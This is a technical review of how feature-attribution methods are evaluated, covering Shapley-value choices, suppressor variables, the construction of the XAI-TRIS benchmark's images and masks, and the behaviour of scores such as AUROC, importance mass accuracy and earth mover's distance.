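Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional expectations depends on the application. To illustrate being true to the model, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, in that order. Following the ranking from marginal expectations lowered the predicted risk much more than following the one from conditional expectations. This was bound to happen because, in such a model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is exactly the change in log odds that results from setting it to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what the method is for but is hardly independent evidence in its favor.

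For the data side, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a regression that sets most weights to zero and tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. When they instead fitted a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes, marginal Shapley values did about as well, in seconds instead of six hours.

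Conditional Shapley values do not have the SAP, although the phrase "true to the data" might suggest that they do. In the two-feature example, they give the suppressor 0.27. The gene experiment could not reveal this because the noise was in the drug response, not in the gene measurements, so there was nothing for a suppressor to cancel. Chen and colleagues were instead concerned with how to treat features that are informative but redundant. In another of their examples, a model predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index receives importance under conditional expectations although the model does not include it. They suggest that this could help expose a model that relies on stand-ins for an excluded sensitive feature.

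Later work has added options but has not settled the question. Heskes and colleagues' *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) measures a feature's total effect on the prediction, including effects that pass through other features. Martin and Haufe report that this version still gives carbohydrate intake a misleading negative score in their breakfast example. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still describes the choice between model and data as a well-known tension, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates and compares both versions.

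Even with full access to a model, it is not always clear what it means for the model to "use" a feature. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) simulated data with two nearly identical features, both unrelated to the target. A linear model trained on these data contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is close to zero for every realistic input. Permutation importance still marked both features as relevant, because shuffling one feature means the two terms no longer cancel. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, cautions that they capture reliance under one particular way of disturbing the data. Results can differ if the data are disturbed in another way.

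### XOR breaks the one-feature definition

The data-based definition has a difficulty of its own, which one of the XAI-TRIS tasks brings out. The task is named XOR after "exclusive or", the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Every image contains a T-shaped figure and an L-shaped figure at fixed places, and each figure is either brighter or darker than the background would otherwise be. The class depends on whether the two figures match:

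| T | L | Class |
|---|---|---|
| brighter | brighter | 0 |
| darker | darker | 0 |
| brighter | darker | 1 |
| darker | brighter | 1 |

All four combinations are equally common, so in both classes each pixel of the T is brightened in half of the images and darkened in the other half. The background does not depend on the class either, so the pixel's brightness is independent of the target. The same is true of every pixel of the L and of the background, so F⁺(dep) is empty. Read literally, the SAP would require a blank map, even for a network that classifies every image correctly.

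The benchmark's ground-truth mask contains both figures. This mask is equivalent to the definition by Wilming, Budding and colleagues for the linear task (LIN), where the T appears only in one class and the L only in the other, and for the multiplicative task (MULT), where the shape changes how much a pixel's brightness varies. It is not equivalent for XOR, although Clark and colleagues say it is for all three tasks with fixed shapes. They do not claim equivalence for the task with moving shapes (RIGID), which has a similar problem. Away from the edges, a T and an L cover any given pixel equally often, so a single pixel gives almost no information about which shape is present.

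The mistake does not affect the images or the scores. Elsewhere, Clark and colleagues require an important feature to have a statistical association with the target or to be "associated to it by construction", and the XOR pixels qualify only under the second condition.

The argument from purposes has the same difficulty. If the gene interaction in Haufe and colleagues' example of scientific discovery is like XOR, each gene alone is independent of the disease, and a method with the SAP could not highlight any of them. Most real interactions probably produce some association between the individual genes and the disease, but those that don't are the hardest to find by other means. In Martin and Haufe's product of two features, each feature is also uninformative by itself, but only if the values are −1 and +1. With the printed values 0 and 1, the product is 1 only if both features are 1, so each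 feature is informative by itself.

### Conditional dependence readmits the suppressor

An obvious fix is to count a feature as important if it depends on the target once some other features are known. The XOR pixels then count as important, because when the L is brighter, a brighter T means class 0 and a darker T means class 1.

Unfortunately, it also admits suppressors, because the suppressor in the two-feature model, x₂, is highly informative once x₁ is known. A value of x₁ = 0.2 by itself gives class +1 a probability of 62%, but this rises to 99.9% if x₂ = −0.8 and falls to about 1% if x₂ = 0.8. Ewald and colleagues, who also use XOR to separate the two kinds of dependence, conclude that no single importance score can give insight into more than one kind. They add that a doctor may have good reasons to ask about either. She may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease,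 which would exclude suppressors, or which ones she must measure to get the best prediction, which would include them.

The table compares the definitions for a classifier that makes the best possible use of the image.

| Feature | Influences the output | Dependent on the target by itself | Dependent given other features | In the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape pixel, LIN | yes | yes | yes | yes |
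| Shape pixel, XOR | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Background pixel that acts as a suppressor | yes | no | yes | no |
| Background pixel with independent noise | no | no | no | no |

The XOR pixel and the suppressor differ only in the last column. A narrower criterion can tell them apart in these images by counting only features that belong to a smallest informative set. The features in such a set together depend on the target, but no smaller part of the set does. One pixel from the T and one from the L form such a set. A background pixel never belongs to one, because it adds information only to sets that are already informative without it. For LIN, MULT and XOR, this criterion reproduces the mask.

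No criterion based on the data alone can determine in general which features a correct explanation may highlight. Suppose two gene variants each occur in half of the population, independently of each other, and people have a disease if they carry exactly one of them. In a second situation, half of the population has a disease, and a faulty device reports each person's status correctly or reversed, depending on a coin toss. The two features are the device's report and the result of the coin toss. Both situations produce the same four combinations of features and disease, equally often, so no amount of data on these three variables can show which situation is real. Yet in the first situation both features cause the disease, while in the second the coin toss is pure noise that helps to decode the report.

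Clark and colleagues avoid the problem because they wrote the program that generates the images. Their mask contains the pixels where the program placed a shape, regardless of each pixel's statistics. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* relies on the same kind of knowledge in a small XOR example with three features. Each feature is independent of the target on its own, but the paper calls only the third a suppressor because it was built from noise alone. Nobody knows for certain how real data were generated, so researchers can use the definition to grade a method on synthetic data but cannot simply apply it to a hospital's records.

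### What an XOR score measures

A score on XOR therefore shows how well a map locates the pixels that encode the class, not whether it satisfies the SAP. A method that strictly applied the SAP to each pixel separately would return a blank map and score badly. Assigning importance to the background is still an error under both the SAP and the mask, so XOR images with correlated backgrounds remain a fair test of whether a method highlights suppressors.

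Clark and colleagues note that a model may use only some of the pixels in the mask, and that a map showing only those pixels must count as equally correct. In LIN, a classifier could rely on the T alone, since its absence indicates the other class, but in XOR, a classifier that sees only the T can do no better than chance. Yet a map confined to the T would get the maximum score in both tasks on any metric that measures only the share of importance inside the mask.

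## How the test images and their ground-truth masks are made

XAI-TRIS extends a simpler benchmark, in which anyone can point to the suppressors. Wilming and colleagues composed each of its images, 8 by 8 pixels in size, from three layers:

image = u × signal pattern + v × distractor pattern + noise

The number u depends on the class, and v is a random number unrelated to it. The signal pattern has blobs in the two left corners, and the distractor pattern has blobs in the two upper corners. The upper right contains only the distractor, so it acts as a suppressor that a classifier can subtract from the upper left.

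The lower left shows the signal without the distractor, but every pixel also contains its own noise. A classifier can average away some of this noise by combining both signal corners, so it benefits from removing the distractor from the upper left instead of ignoring the top of the image.

Methods based on activation patterns did best on these images, while some of the most popular methods gave the suppressors a good deal of importance. But a single weighted sum of pixels solves the task, so it doesn't require a neural network, and the interference has the same layout in every image. For XAI-TRIS, Clark and colleagues replaced the blobs with block-shaped figures, added three tasks that no weighted sum can solve, and replaced the single distractor with a background that varies from image to image. These changes gave them less control over the suppressors. In *EXACT*, a paper about a shared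 platform for such benchmarks, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that, unlike the linear benchmark, XAI-TRIS does not specify its suppressors exactly or measure their strength.

### Building one image

An XAI-TRIS image starts as an empty grid of 64 by 64 pixels, 4,096 in all. The generating program picks one of two classes with equal probability and draws a tetromino, a figure of four square blocks, as in the game Tetris. In three of the four tasks, each block measures 8 by 8 pixels, so the figure covers 256 pixels. These pixels get the value 1, and the rest stay at 0.

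Clark and colleagues chose only two figures, the T and the L, because each looks different in all four quarter-turn orientations. A square always looks the same, and a straight bar repeats after half a turn. The T and the L also have the same area and the same perimeter (ten block sides), so a classifier can't tell them apart by total brightness or total amount of edge.

The program then blurs the figure slightly so that its edges blend into the background. It uses a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. In principle this filter spreads the figure over the whole image, so the program sets every value below 5% of the maximum back to 0.

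The background is a separate grid of the same size. In the simplest case it contains 4,096 independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For three of the four tasks, the program adds figure and background:

x = α·R(H(a)) + (1 − α)·G(η)

Here a is the figure, H is the blurring of its edges, and R is a random shift and rotation, used only in RIGID. The background noise is η, and G is a second, much stronger smoothing filter for the CORR background; for WHITE, G does nothing. The signal weight α lies between 0, where the image is pure background, and 1, where it is the figure alone.

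Before adding the two components, the program puts them on a common scale. It collects the figures of the whole dataset in a matrix A and divides them all by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

‖A‖ = √( Σₙ Σⱼ aⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾² )

where n runs over the images and j over the pixels. It does the same with the backgrounds. Both components then have the same sum of squares over the dataset, and α alone sets the balance between them.

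An equal sum of squares does not make them equally bright, because the figure packs its share into a few pixels. In LIN, a figure covers one sixteenth of the image, so before mixing, each of its pixels is √16 = 4 times as bright as the background's standard deviation. (This ignores the blurred edges, which change the numbers somewhat.) After mixing, the contrast is

4α / (1 − α) background standard deviations

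In XOR, where two figures cover an eighth of the image, the factor is 2.8 instead of 4. In RIGID, where a smaller figure covers one sixty-fourth, it is 8. A signal weight α of 0.2 therefore gives a contrast of 1 in LIN, 0.7 in XOR and 2 in RIGID, so α alone is not enough to judge which of two tasks is harder.

A figure can also be far too faint to see and still be easy to classify. Suppose it changes each pixel by a tenth of a standard deviation, which in LIN corresponds to an α of about 0.024. With independent noise, a classifier that uses one pixel is right about 52% of the time, but one that combines all 512 pixels where a figure can appear is right about 87%.

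In the last step, the program rescales the images to values between −1 and 1. According to Clark and colleagues, it divides every image by the largest absolute value in the whole dataset, which doesn't affect the difficulty of the task because the constant is the same for all images. In their later study of whitening, they instead describe dividing each image by its own largest value. This would make the same figure brighter in some images than in others. It would also make the background depend very slightly on the figure, since a bright figure pixel can set the scale for the whole image.

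Each dataset contains 40,000 such images, split into 36,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The four tasks and three backgrounds make twelve datasets at each signal weight.

### Four tasks, three of which defeat a linear classifier

In LIN, every image of class 0 has a T in the same position near the upper left corner, and every image of class 1 has an L in the same position near the lower right corner. A classifier can therefore add up the pixels where the T would be, subtract those where the L would be, and choose the class by the sign of the result.

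MULT uses the same figures in the same places but multiplies them into the background:

x = (1 − α·R(H(a))) · G(η)

The factor that multiplies the background noise is 1 outside the figure, so the background there is unchanged. Inside the figure, the factor is less than 1, so the figure appears as a patch of weaker noise.

The published recipe for MULT cannot be quite right, because it applies the same normalisation to the figures as in the additive tasks. The norm of 40,000 figures of 256 pixels is about 3,200, so each figure pixel would have a value of about 1/3,200, and the factor would differ from 1 by less than 0.04%. On a WHITE background, even the best possible classifier would then be right barely more than half the time. The actual images must use larger values, and the examples below assume a value of 1 for each figure pixel.

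With α = 0.5, a pixel of the T has half its usual standard deviation in class 0 and its full standard deviation in class 1, so its variance is four times as large in class 1. Its mean is zero in both classes.

RIGID is additive again, but the figure can appear in any of four orientations and anywhere it fits completely within the image, so only its shape indicates the class. Clark and colleagues made its blocks 4 pixels wide instead of 8 to allow more positions. The smaller figure fits into a box of 12 by 8 pixels, which gives 53 × 57 = 3,021 positions for each orientation if it can start at any pixel.

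XOR puts both figures into every image at fixed places and either adds or subtracts each one. The class depends on whether their signs match.

The benchmark's linear classifier fails on all of the last three tasks for the same reason. It is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability. At zero weights, the slope of its training loss is proportional to the difference between the average images of the two classes. If the averages are the same, the slope is zero. Because the loss is bowl-shaped, zero weights are then the best solution, and the model gives every image the same probability.

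| Task | Average image of class 0 | Average image of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LIN | bright T, upper left | bright L, lower right |
| MULT | blank | blank |
| RIGID | faint, nearly even brightness | almost the same |
| XOR | blank | blank |

In XOR, the bright and dark versions of each figure cancel in the average. In MULT, the noise averages to zero, whether or not a figure weakens it. In RIGID, a given pixel belongs to the figure in about one image out of 64, and away from the borders this rate is the same for the T and the L.

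Setting the weights by hand instead of using this training procedure could give accuracy a little better than chance. In XOR, a rule that adds up both figures and assigns the image to class 0 only if the total is clearly positive gets three of the four sign combinations right. Its accuracy without noise is therefore 75%, below the 80% that Clark and colleagues require to count a task as learned. In MULT with α = 0.5, the best single threshold on a weighted sum reaches about 58%, because sums over the T's position vary less when the T is present.

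A network with even one hidden layer can get around the problem by computing the absolute value of a pixel from two units, one that passes on positive values and one that passes on negative values with the sign reversed. In MULT, it can then compare the average absolute value in the T's place with that in the L's place. In XOR, it can compare the absolute value of the two figures' sum with that of their difference. RIGID is harder for such a network because it must handle thousands of positions, whereas a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere. A T has eight corners and an L has six, so a network could in principle tell them apart by detecting corners, without recognising the whole figure.

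The argument for MULT holds only approximately when the backgrounds are photographs. Many photographs have a bright sky at the top, so the pixels at the T's position may be brighter than average in both classes. Multiplying them by a factor below 1 would then lower their mean in class 0, and a linear classifier could use that difference to separate the classes.

### How smoothing creates suppressors

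On a WHITE background, the noise in each pixel is independent of the noise in every other pixel. Pixels outside the figure therefore can't help estimate the noise beneath the figure, so an ideal classifier would ignore them.

CORR starts from the same noise and passes it through a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of the original noise around it, and two neighbouring pixels average almost the same values. Away from the borders, the correlation between two pixels at a distance of d pixels is

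exp(−d² / (4 × 10²)) = exp(−d² / 400)

The noise looks like soft clouds. The correlation between the noise at two pixels is 0.998 when they are adjacent, 0.88 when they are 7 pixels apart, 0.37 at 20 and 0.11 at 30. Much of the noise under the figure can therefore be estimated from a background pixel a few pixels away, which makes that pixel a suppressor.

For example, take a pixel in the middle of one arm of the T in LIN, and suppose that the T makes it brighter by one standard deviation of the background. The arm is 8 pixels wide, so the pixels 7 steps away on either side lie outside the figure, even after the program has blurred its edges. Call the middle pixel x₁ and the other two x₂ and x₃. With x₁ alone, a classifier can tell whether the T is present 69% of the time. With x₂ and x₃ alone, it can only guess. But together they predict 97% of the variance of the noise in x₁. The best combination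 is

x₁ − 0.55·(x₂ + x₃)

which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.17 and raises the accuracy to 99.8%. The two background pixels have 52% of the total absolute weight, and under the benchmark's rules all of it would count as false-positive attribution if an attribution method returned the weights as its map.

This is the two-feature model of the earlier sections with a second suppressor. A trained classifier can distribute these weights across thousands of pixels in many ways, so we can't tell from the procedure for generating the images alone how much it will rely on any one background pixel. This is what *EXACT* means by suppressors without exact specification.

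The same mechanism works in the other tasks. In XOR, the classifier can subtract the predicted noise before it compares the signs of the two figures. In MULT, it can divide the pixel's value by the predicted noise. If the noise predicted from the surrounding pixels is 2 and the pixel's value is 1, the pixel is probably part of a figure. Smoothing the noise still doesn't help a linear classifier in either task, because it doesn't change the average images.

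The background still carries no information about the class, because the program draws the noise independently of the label and the image contains only this noise outside the figure. In a later paper, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, the caption below the example images describes the CORR noise as "correlated with the label". This must be a mistake, because the paper's text states that background pixels "carry no direct class information" and the noise is independent of the label in its equations too. The noise outside the figure is correlated with the noise beneath the figure. If it were correlated with the label, background pixels would be legitimate evidence and the mask would be wrong to exclude them.

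Smoothing the background also removes almost all of its fine detail, so even a faint outline stands out against it. The difference between two adjacent background pixels has a standard deviation of 1.41 in WHITE and only 0.07 in CORR, in units of the background's standard deviation. Going from WHITE to CORR therefore turns background pixels into suppressors and also makes the figure's edges much easier to detect. If attribution methods score lower on CORR than on WHITE, that drop alone is not enough to tell which change caused it.

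For the third background, IMAGENET, Clark and colleagues used photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. The set has 50,000 photographs, enough to give each of the 40,000 benchmark images its own background. The program scales and crops each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels, converts it to grey and subtracts its average brightness. It does not use the original labels, so a photograph of a dog is as likely to appear with a T as with an L.

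Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, so they should act as suppressors too, although no simple formula gives the strength of the effect. Photographs also contain sharp edges, which make the figure's edges harder to distinguish, and they differ widely in contrast. Since the normalisation applies to the whole dataset, a figure of the same brightness can be obvious in front of a clear sky and invisible in front of a hedge. CORR has a milder form of this problem, because a cloudy background of this size contains fewer than ten independent patches, so some backgrounds come out much flatter than others.

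### The masks

The ground-truth mask F⁺ contains every pixel to which the program gave a non-zero figure value:

F⁺(x) = { j : R(H(a))ⱼ ≠ 0 }

For RIGID, the program applies this rule to each image separately, so the mask moves and turns with the figure and contains only the figure in that image. No single map is therefore correct for the whole model, and researchers cannot average the maps of many images and compare the result with one mask, as they can for the other tasks.

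For LIN and MULT, the mask is the union of both figures, although each image contains only one, because an empty space where the T could have been is as good a sign of class 1 as the L itself. A map that highlights the empty space in the upper left of an L image is therefore correct, though people who didn't know this would probably think it was wrong. In XOR, every image contains both figures, so marking the figures present already gives the union.

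Before blurring, a mask of two figures, each made of four 64-pixel blocks, covers 512 pixels, an eighth of the image. In RIGID, the mask has four 16-pixel blocks and covers 64 pixels.

The blur enlarges the mask, because the mask includes every pixel with at least 5% of the maximum value. Along a straight edge, this adds two rows of pixels, with about 37% and 15% of the figure's full brightness. The third row falls just below the cut-off. Counting these rows and the corners gives the estimates in the last column.

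| Task | Figure pixels in one image | Mask before blurring | Mask after blurring (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN, MULT | 256 | 512 (12.5%) | 860 (21%) |
| XOR | 512 | 512 (12.5%) | 860 (21%) |
| RIGID | 64 | 64 (1.6%) | 160 (4%) |

In LIN, MULT and XOR, about 40% of the mask therefore lies outside the original blocks, and in RIGID about 60% does. The mask treats these pixels the same as those in the middle of a block, although they contain much less of the signal. A map that concentrated on the bright core of a figure would leave much of the mask empty, so it would score lower on a metric that measures how evenly importance fills the mask. An advantage of the wide border is that a map can be off by a pixel or two without immediately counting as wrong.

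### The published code and the small version

Clark and colleagues published the code for generating the images, training the classifiers, and computing and scoring the maps, so anyone can produce new images with a different signal weight. The photographs are not included because of ImageNet's licence terms, so users have to download them separately.

The code can also generate the original version of the benchmark, which has 8 by 8 pixels and no photographs. It needs much less computing power, and Clark and colleagues used it for their study of whitening, with 10,000 images per dataset. Each block is a single pixel, and the recipe does not blur the figures. The mask for LIN, MULT and XOR covers 8 of 64 pixels, or one eighth of the image, the same share as in the large version before blurring. In RIGID, the figure covers 4 of 64 pixels, or 6.3% of the image, four times its share in the large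 version.

The small CORR background also differs from the large one. Its smoothing filter has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, whereas scaling down the large version's filter would give 1.25, so the noise is 2.4 times as smooth relative to the size of the image. Ignoring the borders, which is a rough approximation in such a small image, pixels on opposite sides still have a correlation of about 0.26, compared with practically zero in the large version. The suppressors are also closer to the figure. Every figure pixel has at least one background pixel next to it, and the noise in adjacent pixels has a correlation of about 0.97. Using two background pixels, one on each side of a figure pixel, to cancel its noise would cut the noise's standard deviation to about 1/25 of its original value, compared with 1/6 in the example from the large version. A method's scores on the small CORR images are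 therefore a poor guide to its scores on the large ones, even for the same task.

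## How an importance map is scored against the mask

To compare methods over thousands of images, researchers compute a single score for each pair of importance map and mask. Clark and colleagues score only the test images that every suitable classifier labels correctly, so that an attribution method isn't penalized for a classifier's mistake.

### Why a missing pixel should cost less than a false one

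Importance outside the mask is always an error under the benchmark's rules, but missing importance inside it may not be, because a classifier may need only part of the mask. Suppose the T in LIN is three standard deviations brighter than a WHITE background. A classifier that uses one pixel of the T is right 93% of the time, and one that averages ten of them is almost never wrong. A map showing only those ten pixels would describe the second classifier correctly, even with most of the mask empty.

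Many older tests give a very low score to a map that highlights only a few pixels, even if all of them are correct. They turn the map into a set of highlighted pixels, then divide the number of pixels in both the set and the object by the number in either. A map that highlights ten pixels, all inside a 512-pixel mask, scores 0.02. Arras and colleagues object to this score because it favours maps that cover the whole object.

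However, nobody knows exactly which mask pixels a trained network uses, so scoring omissions leniently also means being lenient toward maps that leave out pixels the network relies on.

### Scores that use only the order of the pixels

A 4 by 4 pixel grid with the mask in the upper left corner is enough to show how the scores differ. In the diagram, the filled squares in each map have equal importance, and the other squares have none.

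```
mask       one pixel   shifted by 1   shifted by 2   border
■ ■ · ·    ■ · · ·     · ■ ■ ·        · · ■ ■        · · ■ ·
■ ■ · ·    · · · ·     · ■ ■ ·        · · ■ ■        · · ■ ·
· · · ·    · · · ·     · · · ·        · · · ·        ■ ■ ■ ·
· · · ·    · · · ·     · · · ·        · · · ·        · · · ·
```

For their linear benchmark, Wilming and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen mask pixel has a higher importance score than a randomly chosen background pixel, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one 0.5. Every mask pixel counts equally, so AUROC penalises sparse maps. The map with one correct pixel gets 0.63, because the other three mask pixels are tied with the background.

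AUROC also penalizes false positives too lightly when the mask is small. The mask in RIGID covers roughly 160 of 4,096 pixels. If 200 background pixels ranked above the entire figure, the AUROC would still be 0.95, even though the 160 highest-ranked pixels would all be background.

Wilming and colleagues therefore added a second score, precision at 90% specificity. The tester lowers a threshold as far as possible while keeping at least 90% of the background pixels below it. The score is the share of pixels above the threshold that belong to the mask. Wilming and colleagues argue that mask pixels with low importance do not affect the result, but this holds only if the rest of the map is exactly zero. The one-pixel map on the grid scores a perfect 1 when its other fifteen pixels are zero. If they have tiny random values instead, the tester can lower the threshold until one of the twelve background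 pixels is above it, and the score usually drops to 0.5.

In the linear benchmark, permutation importance, which produced very sparse maps, was closer to the other methods on the precision score than on AUROC. The ranking of the methods was similar under both scores, so sparsity explains only part of permutation importance's poor result.

Top-k precision is the share of the k pixels with the highest importance that lie inside the mask, where k is the number of pixels in the mask. Arras and colleagues call it relevance rank accuracy. A map scores 1 only if it ranks every mask pixel above the background, so their claim that the score does not require a map to cover the whole object is hard to accept. If a map highlights ten of 512 mask pixels, the other 502 places in the top 512 go to whichever pixels rank next. Clark and colleagues moved their precision results to an appendix and relied on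 two scores that use the amount of importance as well as its order.

### Scores that use the amount of importance

Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of a map's total importance that lies inside the mask:

IMA = Σ_{j∈F⁺} |sⱼ| / Σⱼ |sⱼ|

Here sⱼ is the importance of pixel j. The formula is the same as for the "relevance mass accuracy" that Arras and colleagues used on CLEVR-XAI. The score does not depend on how the importance is distributed within the mask, so a map that omits most of a figure can still score 1. It also does not depend on where the false positives are, so importance assigned to a pixel next to the figure lowers the score as much as the same importance in the opposite corner.

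The earth mover's distance (EMD) does take position into account. The calculation treats the importance as earth and the mask as the place where it should end up:

1. Scale the map so that its total importance is 1.
2. Spread a total of 1 evenly over the pixels of the mask.
3. Find the cheapest way to turn the first distribution into the second, where moving an amount t over a distance d costs t × d.
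4. Divide the cost by the greatest distance between any two pixels, and subtract the result from 1.

In symbols,

EMD score = 1 − (1/δ_max) · min Σᵢⱼ tᵢⱼ·dᵢⱼ

where tᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and dᵢⱼ is the straight-line distance between them. The greatest distance δ_max is 4.24 on the small grid and 89.1 on the benchmark's images.

Papers differ in whether higher or lower scores are better. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* reports the importance mass error, which is 1 − IMA, and uses "EMD" for the normalised cost itself, whereas XAI-TRIS subtracts that cost from 1. Lower values are better for both of the paper's scores, and an "EMD" of 0.2 there corresponds to 0.8 in XAI-TRIS.

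### How the scores rank the same maps

On the small grid, if all the importance is on one mask pixel, a quarter of it stays, half moves by 1 and the last quarter moves diagonally by 1.41, so the EMD is 0.85. Shifting a block by one column gives an EMD of 1, and shifting it by two columns gives 2. The table also includes a uniform map, which gives all sixteen pixels the same importance. For top-4 precision, ties count as if broken at random.

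| Map | IMA | EMD score | Top-4 precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mask pixel | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Block shifted by one column | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Block shifted by two columns | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Border outside the mask | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The first map omits three pixels but contains no false positives, while half of the second map is wrong. The second map scores better on AUROC and top-4 precision. The first scores clearly better on IMA, but only 0.04 better on the EMD score.

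A map can get a high EMD score without overlapping the mask at all. All the importance in the border map is outside the mask, yet it scores higher than the uniform map, which has a quarter of its importance inside. The effect is larger on the benchmark's own images because the greatest distance is so long (89.1 pixels). In RIGID, the mask, including its blurred edges, fits into a box 16 pixels long. A copy of the mask shifted by 16 pixels along the image therefore has no overlap with the original, but its EMD score is 1 − 16/89.1 = 0.82. Clark and colleagues report an average EMD score of about 0.7 for random noise in this task.

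This matters particularly for suppressors, because the most useful ones lie just outside the figure. A method that assigned all importance to them would get an EMD score close to 1 but an IMA of 0.

Clark and colleagues designed the EMD score to put little weight on omissions, though they acknowledge that it does not ignore them completely. The penalty is mild for small gaps within a figure but large when a map omits one of two separate figures. For a LIN classifier that relies on the T alone, half of the importance in a correct map must move to where the L would be. If the centres of the two figures are 40 pixels apart, a plausible distance for shapes near opposite corners, the EMD is 20 and the score is about 0.78. The EMD score would thus rank a correct map of such a classifier below random noise, which averages about 0.875 in this task, whereas the IMA would be 1.

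### Chance levels

A random map gives every pixel the same expected share of the importance, so its expected IMA is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. By the earlier estimates for the blurred masks, this is about 0.21 in LIN, MULT and XOR, and about 0.04 in RIGID. An IMA of 0.3 is thus not far above chance in XOR but more than seven times the chance level in RIGID. The chance level is the same for top-k precision and approximately the same for precision at 90% specificity.

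The size of the mask also affects the IMA of good maps. Suppose a map gives every mask pixel an importance of 1 and every background pixel a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The figure would be easy to see. But RIGID has almost 4,000 background pixels, and their absolute values average 0.08. These add up to about 314, compared with 160 inside the mask, so the IMA is 0.34. The same kind of map in LIN gets 0.77. A low IMA in RIGID can therefore come from many tiny errors, a few large ones, or both, and you have to look at the map to tell which.

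Chance levels for the EMD score are about 0.7 and 0.875, which leaves only a narrow range above chance, so methods of very different quality can get similar scores. Clark and colleagues propose that future versions subtract the average score of random maps and perhaps divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average would make the tasks easier to compare, but it wouldn't fix the problem with maps that miss the figure by a few pixels.

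### What absolute values hide

All these scores use absolute values, since an importance map may contain negative numbers. With signed values, IMA could be meaningless. For example, a map with a total of 3 inside the mask and −2 outside would get an IMA of 3/(3 − 2) = 3.

Taking the absolute value removes the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. In LIN, a map of an L image might correctly mark the L as evidence for class 1 and the empty area where the T would be as evidence against class 0. A map with both signs reversed would be wrong about the effect of every pixel but would get the same score.

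Taking absolute values also prevents errors from cancelling out. Wilming and colleagues averaged the absolute maps of many images into one map for the whole model. Background values that vary randomly around zero would disappear from an ordinary average, but in an average of absolute values they leave a uniform importance of about 80% of their standard deviation, no matter how many images the average includes.

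Another option is to set negative values to zero, which Arras and colleagues tried among ten ways of combining the three colour values of each pixel. When suppressors are present, the choice between this and absolute values can change the score. In the two-feature model, the gradient was 0.70 for the informative feature and −0.71 for the suppressor. The IMA is 0.50 with absolute values, but setting negative values to zero removes the suppressor and raises the IMA to a perfect 1. If the noise correlation were reversed, both values would be positive and the IMA would be 0.50 with either method. Absolute values are therefore the safer choice for a test of false positives, even though they discard the sign.

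### Four maps that consult no model

Clark and colleagues also score four maps that anyone could make without a classifier:

- The Sobel filter estimates how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel, using one small grid of weights for the horizontal direction and another for the vertical.
- The Laplace filter uses a single symmetrical grid to compare a pixel with its surroundings. Its output is zero where the brightness is constant or rises at a steady rate.
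- The random map draws a number between −1 and 1 for each pixel.
- The fourth map is the absolute value of the image itself, so the brightest and darkest pixels count as the most important.

The random map gives the chance score, and the image itself, used as a map, shows how far the figure stands out by brightness alone. When the figure is one standard deviation brighter than a WHITE background, the average absolute value of a mask pixel rises only from 0.80 to about 1.17, so the image scores close to chance. The two edge filters show how well a tester can score by looking for outlines.

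If an attribution method scores no better than one of these maps, its score is not evidence that using the model helped to locate the important pixels. Clark and colleagues argue that a method should beat such maps to justify its use in practice, which is a reasonable minimum. But an edge filter that outscores a method is not thereby a better explanation, because it would return the same map for an untrained network or for one that relied on a watermark in the corner.

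The edge filters benefit from the design of the XAI-TRIS images, because every figure in them belongs to the mask. In CLEVR-XAI, an edge filter would outline every object in the scene, including those irrelevant to the question. Adding an irrelevant third figure to the XAI-TRIS images would cause the same problem. In LIN and MULT, the filters are already at a disadvantage because they cannot mark the empty part of the mask. They have no such disadvantage in XOR and RIGID, and with CORR backgrounds the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method in both tasks.

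Clark and colleagues examined how the EMD score treats different kinds of map by scoring the correct map and four artificial "explanation strategies" on the small version of the benchmark. The strategy that highlighted the figure's outline scored lowest of the four, below one that highlighted a subset of the correct pixels. They conclude that the score penalises omissions less than top-k precision does. They also point out that edge filters beat many attribution methods even though the score seems to work against outlines.

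The second point probably doesn't carry over to the large images. In the small version, the figure is one pixel thick, so its outline lies outside the mask. In the large version, the blurred mask extends about two pixels beyond the blocks, so an outline along their edges lies entirely inside it and has an IMA of 1. In XOR, the importance would move less than two pixels on average to fill the mask, which gives an EMD score of about 0.98.

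## Results for sixteen methods on three kinds of model

Clark and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the XAI-TRIS images. The simplest is a logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. The multi-layer perceptron has four fully connected layers, so each unit in its first layer has a separate weight for each of the 4,096 pixels. The convolutional network has four blocks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 filters. Each filter covers a 4 by 4 window and slides across the image one pixel at a time. Each block ends with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 window.

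Each network was trained for 500 passes through the training images, and the version with the lowest loss on the validation images was kept. No model used regularisation, which would have discouraged large weights.

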